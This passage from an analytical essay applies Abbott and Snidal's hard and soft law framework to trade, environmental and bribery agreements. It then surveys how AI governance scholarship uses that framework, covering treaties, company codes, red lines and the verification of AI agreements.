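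Under the GATT, a state that lost a dispute could veto the result, and the WTO's founders removed the veto. The share of complaints brought against rich countries then fell from 87 to 64 percent, when it should have risen if the veto had let them cheat freely. Developing countries did bring a larger share of complaints, up from 19 to 33 percent, but about half of their first 20 WTO cases were against one another. Goldstein and Martin conclude from this that the weaker GATT had already restrained powerful states fairly well. They had only a few years of WTO cases, and they note that states choose which disputes to bring, so selection is a problem here too. Still, the success of trade treaties is not in itself evidence for the hardest forms of law, because much of the liberalization took place under the GATT.

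### When soft law becomes hard

States can also comply well with non-binding agreements. The law professor Dinah Shelton directed a three-year project on these agreements for the American Society of International Law, and de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999), in *Commitment and Compliance*, present its early findings. States complied well with UN resolutions against driftnet fishing, which set out clearly what they had to stop doing, but less well with the much vaguer Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Monitoring and a link to a binding treaty also helped. In this project's cases, precision seemed to matter even where obligation was low.

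Shelton's project found that few soft agreements stood entirely alone, but not all of the agreements led toward treaties. In human rights, governments mostly used non-binding texts to prepare for binding ones. In environmental policy, the treaty usually came first, and soft law filled in its details. Arms control negotiators sometimes used soft law to reaffirm a treaty and put pressure on states that had not joined it.

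The rules on trade in hazardous chemicals are one of the clearer cases of soft law becoming hard. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme followed with guidelines on chemicals in 1987. In 1989 both organizations added a procedure called prior informed consent, under which importing governments state whether they will accept certain dangerous chemicals and exporting governments try to make their companies comply with those decisions. In 1992 governments raised the possibility of a binding version in Agenda 21, which was itself non-binding. They began negotiating in 1996 and adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998. The convention entered into force in 2004.

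The convention made the procedure binding, but delegation changed much less. The parties still decide by consensus which chemicals to list, and a few have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos. The parties did not adopt a procedure for dealing with non-compliance until 2019, more than 20 years after they adopted the convention.

The OECD moved faster on bribery, taking under four years to get from its 1994 recommendation to the 1997 convention. American law had banned foreign bribery since 1977, and exporters bound by it complained that their competitors could still pay bribes. In 1996 OECD members also recommended that governments stop letting companies deduct bribes from their taxable income, which several still did. The convention took effect in February 1999. Abbott and Snidal returned to the case in *Values and Interests* (2002), which attributes the result to the interplay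 between actors who wanted fair competition and actors who thought corruption was wrong. A non-binding recommendation was useful to both, because campaigners could hold governments to a public promise and each government could see whether its competitors were acting before it bound itself.

Neither history proves that the soft stage caused the hard one. American pressure continued throughout the OECD talks and might have produced a convention without the recommendation. The evidence for a causal link is somewhat better in the chemicals case, since negotiators adopted a procedure that governments had used for years. That fits Abbott and Snidal's idea that soft law gives states time to learn. But tracing treaties back to their origins misses the soft law that never hardened.

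Forests are an example of soft law staying soft. Governments failed to agree on a treaty in 1992, partly because developing countries with large forests saw one as a threat to their sovereignty, and settled for non-binding principles. Fifteen years later, the UN General Assembly adopted a new text on forests, which again had "non-legally binding" in its title.

Soft law can also remain soft and change very little. In 2010 WHO members adopted a voluntary code meant to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from poor countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews with informed people in four high-income countries four years later. Most said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation, almost the same result as in an earlier round of interviews after 11 months. Interviews may miss some of the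 code's influence, since it can affect officials without anyone tracing a decision back to it, but there was little sign of momentum toward anything stronger.

### Rules as weapons

Shaffer and Pollack argue that scholars of all schools had treated soft law only as an alternative to hard law or as a complement to it, either as a first step or a supplement. They had missed a third relationship, in which hard and soft law are antagonists. Shaffer and Pollack attribute this antagonism to states rather than to the rules themselves. States that dislike an existing rule promote a new one elsewhere to undermine it. Shaffer and Pollack expect this mainly where powerful states disagree over who gains and where several international bodies cover the same subject. They expect soft and hard law to build on each other where powerful states agree, much as the older literature describes.

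Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The WTO's agreement on food safety, in force since 1995, requires governments to base restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. This suited the United States, whose farmers were planting the new crops. The EU stopped approving new varieties in 1998 and backed a separate treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in 2000. The protocol lets a country refuse modified organisms even when the evidence of harm is incomplete. It is binding but has no compulsory court, so in Abbott and Snidal's terms it is softer than WTO law.

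The two sides also fought inside the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes voluntary international food standards. The WTO agreement presumes that a national measure is lawful if it conforms to those standards, so delegates who had once dealt mostly with technical questions now had to think about possible lawsuits. In 1995, in a related dispute over growth hormones in beef, the commission approved standards by only 33 votes to 29. Shaffer and Pollack call this kind of change the "hardening" of soft law. They regard it as a loss because states start to bargain strategically where they used to share information and persuade one another.

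Hard law can soften in the same conflict. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the EU in 2003. In 2006 the panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals, but it avoided deciding whether the foods were safe and declined to apply the biosafety protocol, to which the complainants were not parties. The complainants won, but the ruling left governments unsure how much precaution WTO law allows. Shaffer and Pollack do not think such conflicts are necessarily regrettable, because they can make decision makers in one body take account of developments in another.

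Abbott and Snidal's account can accommodate much of this. Shaffer and Pollack measure law on the same three dimensions. They expect a state to prefer hard law when it is sure of its interests and can win enough support from other countries, and to settle for soft law otherwise, which is close to Abbott and Snidal's reasoning about uncertainty and contracting costs. Abbott and Snidal also consider power and compromise, so their account allows for states that want different things.

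The legal weight of one agreement can depend on another. This is harder to fit into Abbott and Snidal's theory, because they usually take agreements one at a time and ask what the parties gain and lose by a given form. The EU's reasons for supporting the biosafety protocol make little sense without the WTO agreement it wanted to counter. The Codex standards are a problem for measuring how hard a law is, as well as for the theory of how parties choose between hard and soft law. The standards were voluntary both before and after 1995, so a researcher who scored them from the commission's own texts would have recorded no change in the year they began to matter in court.

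## How AI governance scholars have used the framework

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply the trade-offs in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* to a new case. Others cite the paper for a single distinction, or use its terms with different definitions. Most agree that AI governance consists largely of soft law, but they don't all mean the same thing by that.

### An international AI body that starts informally

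In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020), legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and computer scientist Judy Goldsmith propose an intergovernmental body to coordinate AI policy, the International Artificial Intelligence Organization. They use Abbott and Snidal's article to consider how formal this body should be, and they choose its definition of hard and soft law because it covers institutions as well as rules.

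To answer this, they combine reasons from Abbott and Snidal, from Guzman and Meyer, and from a later article by Felicity Vabulas and Snidal on informal intergovernmental organizations. They arrive at six trade-offs and apply them to AI one at a time. The first three columns of the table below follow theirs, and the last summarizes their reasoning about AI.

| Trade-off | Hard law or a formal body | Soft law or an informal body | Reasoning about AI |
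|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Binding | Flexible | Violations will be hard to detect, but nobody can yet foresee the problems |
| Authority | Delegated, at high sovereignty cost | Kept by states, at low sovereignty cost | Strong oversight will probably become necessary, but military uses make states reluctant |
| Information | Under collective control | Closely held | States guard what they know about powerful technologies, though a treaty would require sharing |
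| Costs | Low transaction costs in the long term | Low contracting costs at the start | Talks have only begun, and rules are urgent |
| Administration | Complex and centralized | Minimal | A small body is enough until there are binding rules to administer |
| Tasks | Routine management | Crises and uncertainty | AI is new, complex and controversial |

The rows on information and administration draw more on the article on informal organizations than on Abbott and Snidal. All six rows favor an informal start, so Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommend a body, based in a neutral country, that issues non-binding guidelines and standards. They think that an organization with binding powers would suit AI better in the long run, but that governments won't agree to one yet. In the 2000 article's terms, hard law would bring large benefits, but its contracting and sovereignty costs are too high for now.

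They cite the GATT's growth into the WTO as a precedent for hardening later. They also note that some bodies, such as the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, have worked well while staying informal, and they leave open which path an AI body would take. They argue less convincingly that states will probably cooperate sincerely because none can escape the changes AI will bring. They themselves warn of an AI race that encourages countries to neglect safety, and a state that cannot escape a technology may try to master it before its rivals do.

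Since 2020 governments have started informally but have not built the single lead body. Erdélyi and Goldsmith named four existing candidates for that role: the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a UNESCO program, a roundtable in Dubai and the Global Partnership on AI. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, the OECD revised its AI principles in 2024, and the Global Partnership now operates under the OECD. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, neither of which can make binding rules.

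Erdélyi and Goldsmith also hoped that early coordination would stop governments from adopting conflicting rules that would be hard to undo. Some conflicts have appeared anyway. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares how the European Union and South Korea identify the most powerful models. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and it adds two further conditions. A model between the two thresholds therefore faces the EU's extra duties unless its developer rebuts the presumption, but it falls outside Korea's category.

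### From weak treaties to company codes

Abbott and Snidal used the term "soft law" mainly for weaker arrangements between states. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University use it much more broadly. In *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, they define it as a program that creates substantial expectations that governments cannot directly enforce. Any organization, including a company, can write one.

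Their team found 634 such programs for AI published between 2001 and 2019, about 90 percent of them from 2017 to 2019. Public bodies created 36 percent. For about 30 percent, the team found public mention of an enforcement or implementation mechanism. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about the same database, classifies 54 percent of the programs as recommendations or strategies, 25 percent as principles, and only 12 programs as voluntary moratoria or bans. Its examples include Google's AI principles and Deutsche Telekom's guidelines, which each company wrote for its own employees.

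The researchers define a mechanism broadly, counting staff training and commitments from senior managers. Verification by an independent third party is one of the few mechanisms on their list that resembles delegation as Abbott and Snidal used the term in 2000. The share of programs that let an outsider check compliance is therefore probably well below 30 percent. The database also ends before companies released the AI systems that now concern governments most.

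The wider meaning makes sense because private companies build most of the technology. Abbott moved in this direction with his later work on orchestration, in which international bodies govern through intermediaries. But the 2000 theory of choice does not apply easily to company codes, because a company that adopts its own principles has no treaty partner to reassure and gives up no sovereignty. *Soft law 2.0* suggests other incentives for companies to comply, such as avoiding regulation (as video game publishers did by rating their own games) or qualifying for insurance.

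*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites Abbott and Snidal but borrows little from them. Tallberg and colleagues map AI rules along five dimensions, including hard to soft law, centralized or decentralized, and military or civilian. They classify treaties and domestic statutes as hard law, and guidelines, declarations and codes of conduct as soft law. On that basis, they find that global AI governance leans toward soft law, though they call this evidence preliminary.

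In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, Pasqua similarly defines soft law as non-binding norms and guidelines. Pasqua treats the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding treaty, as a case of soft law becoming hard. Under Abbott and Snidal's 2000 definition, the treaty is still soft because it is vague and sets up no court.

Pasqua's other main example of hardening is the EU AI Act of 2024, which drew on ethics guidelines that an expert group had written for the EU in 2019. Abbott and Snidal, however, had in mind governments that learn from a weak agreement and then bind themselves. The European Commission appointed the experts and later proposed the law, so the guidelines were closer to preparatory work than to a first agreement between states.

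### "Must" without binding force

Schwab and colleagues do not cite Abbott and Snidal, but their data are relevant to a problem in the 2000 measure. They studied general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. They call these jurisdictions "middle powers". They found 101 relevant instruments as of July 2026 and coded the legal status of each one separately from the wording of its provisions. Most of the 94 provisions worded as requirements ("must") are outside hard law.

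Some of that gap arises because the researchers count pending bills as non-binding instruments, and drafters write "must" in bills they hope will become law. In risk assessment, for example, all the mandatory wording outside the EU and Korea comes from bills that have not passed.

Japan is a better example of how non-binding guidance can have force in practice. It has no hard law on general-purpose AI, but its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI contains many requirements, which suppliers meet because they want to sell to the government. A Japanese expert told the researchers that people who receive ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank risks losing its license if it ignores the central bank's non-binding guidance on AI.

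Schwab and colleagues record status and wording separately, which avoids much of the confusion between legal status and content in the 2000 scale for obligation. But neither code would have shown how much pressure Japanese suppliers are under. The researchers learned that from interviews, and they held full interviews for only three of the twenty jurisdictions.

They also found that binding instruments tend to be less precise than non-binding ones. Only 5 of the 20 binding instruments define general-purpose AI or something like it, while nearly half of the others do. Abbott and Snidal's theory would predict a similar pattern in agreements between states, because a government can accept precise wording more easily when the wording isn't binding. Most of these instruments are domestic, however, so the finding doesn't test the theory.

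### Three AI instruments on the 2000 scales

The scores below are the author's own and do not come from any of the works discussed. They use Abbott and Snidal's three levels.

| Instrument | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | {O,-,-} | Open for signature since September 2024; binds only states that ratify it, once it is in force |
| EU AI Act | {O,P,D} | In force since August 2024, with duties applying in stages; amended in 2026 |
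| New Delhi summit declaration | {-,-,-} | Endorsed in February 2026; no ratification needed |

The Framework Convention is a treaty, so its obligation is high. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. Its precision is low because it mostly tells governments to adopt measures that serve broad principles, and each government can decide how to deal with private companies. Governments report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation. Someone who counts that reporting as monitoring could give the convention a small d for delegation. Either way, the closest example in the 2000 table is the Vienna Ozone Convention.

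The AI Act is EU legislation rather than a treaty, but Abbott and colleagues scored European competition rules in the same way. The Act binds companies directly. The EU's AI Office can demand information, test models itself and require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and courts can interpret the rules. Its precision score is the least certain of the three. The Act includes numerical thresholds and deadlines, but it tells developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" rather than within a fixed period. Schwab and colleagues also found no official technical standard for these models, and the detailed code of practice binds only the companies that sign it. A small p would be defensible, but the Act would still be hard law, because the AI Office and the courts can make vague provisions more exact.

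The New Delhi declaration is the most recent from the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. It sets out general aims and voluntary initiatives, and gives no outside body authority over the governments that endorsed it. China endorsed it, as did the United States, which had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris. As with the Wassenaar Arrangement, the softer text brought in states that would probably not have accepted a stricter one.

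### The dispute over a binding treaty

Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, argue against relying on AI treaties because treaties take years to negotiate while AI changes quickly, and because they bind only states while companies make many of the important decisions. Experience with other new technologies is also discouraging. The United States, Canada and Australia have not ratified the Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms, and calls for a treaty on nanotechnology led to little hard law. A framework convention can attract more members, but its commitments may stay weak if powerful parties resist strengthening them. Johnson and Bowman prefer partnerships between governments, companies and civil society, at least in the near term.

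The point about companies is the weakest of these, since governments can pass treaty duties on to companies through domestic law, as they did under the OECD's bribery convention. The point about speed has held up better. The Council of Europe's secretary general raised the idea of an AI convention in early 2019. In 2021, Johnson and Bowman thought the EU's draft law had made one unlikely, and wrongly assumed that only EU members could join. Governments did produce a convention, but it took more than five years. According to Schwab and colleagues, its text mentions neither loss of human control over AI nor how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

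Rivalry between the United States and China makes a strict treaty even harder to achieve. Schwab and colleagues summarize the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Tallberg and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier on civilian AI than on military AI, where one state's gain looks like another's loss.

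Supporters of binding rules draw the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Tallberg and colleagues point out that a state with looser rules may gain an advantage. Each state therefore has an incentive to weaken its own rules, even if all would be better off with a common standard. Voluntary rules do little to remove that incentive. Pasqua warns that firms and states may ignore guidelines when commercial or political pressure is strong, and sees this as a serious risk where the stakes are high.

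The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Governments would have few existing laws to copy. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, only 24 concern what an AI system can do, and the rest concern its uses or results. One covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none covers offensive cyber capabilities, though the researchers left out military and national security law. More than half include no way to detect a breach.

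Abbott and Snidal's theory supports arguments for both hard and soft law on advanced AI, as it does for arms control. The large shared gain, the strong temptation to cheat and the difficulty of seeing violations favor hard law, while high sovereignty costs, deep uncertainty and disagreement among powerful states favor soft law.

Verification matters to both arguments. Suppose a government would gain 10 by secretly breaking an agreement, and would lose 30 if caught breaking a treaty but only 5 if caught breaking a declaration. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the expected losses are 6 and 1, so neither agreement deters cheating. If they catch half, the expected losses are 15 and 2.5, so only the treaty deters cheating. Better detection strengthens the case for hard law, but a treaty that nobody can verify may deter cheating no better than a declaration.

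The inspections that would make a treaty credible would also raise its sovereignty costs, because inspectors might need access to military projects or to the models themselves, which companies and governments want to keep secret. Researchers are working on ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used without exposing the model. If these methods work, they would make hard law more effective and easier for states to accept.

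Independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research currently test some advanced models before release, but only because developers let them. Evaluators told researchers that their access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to test a model. No instrument in the twenty jurisdictions requires outside testing. A modest agreement to give testers regular access would be soft law by any of the definitions above, and would help governments learn whether they could enforce a stricter one.
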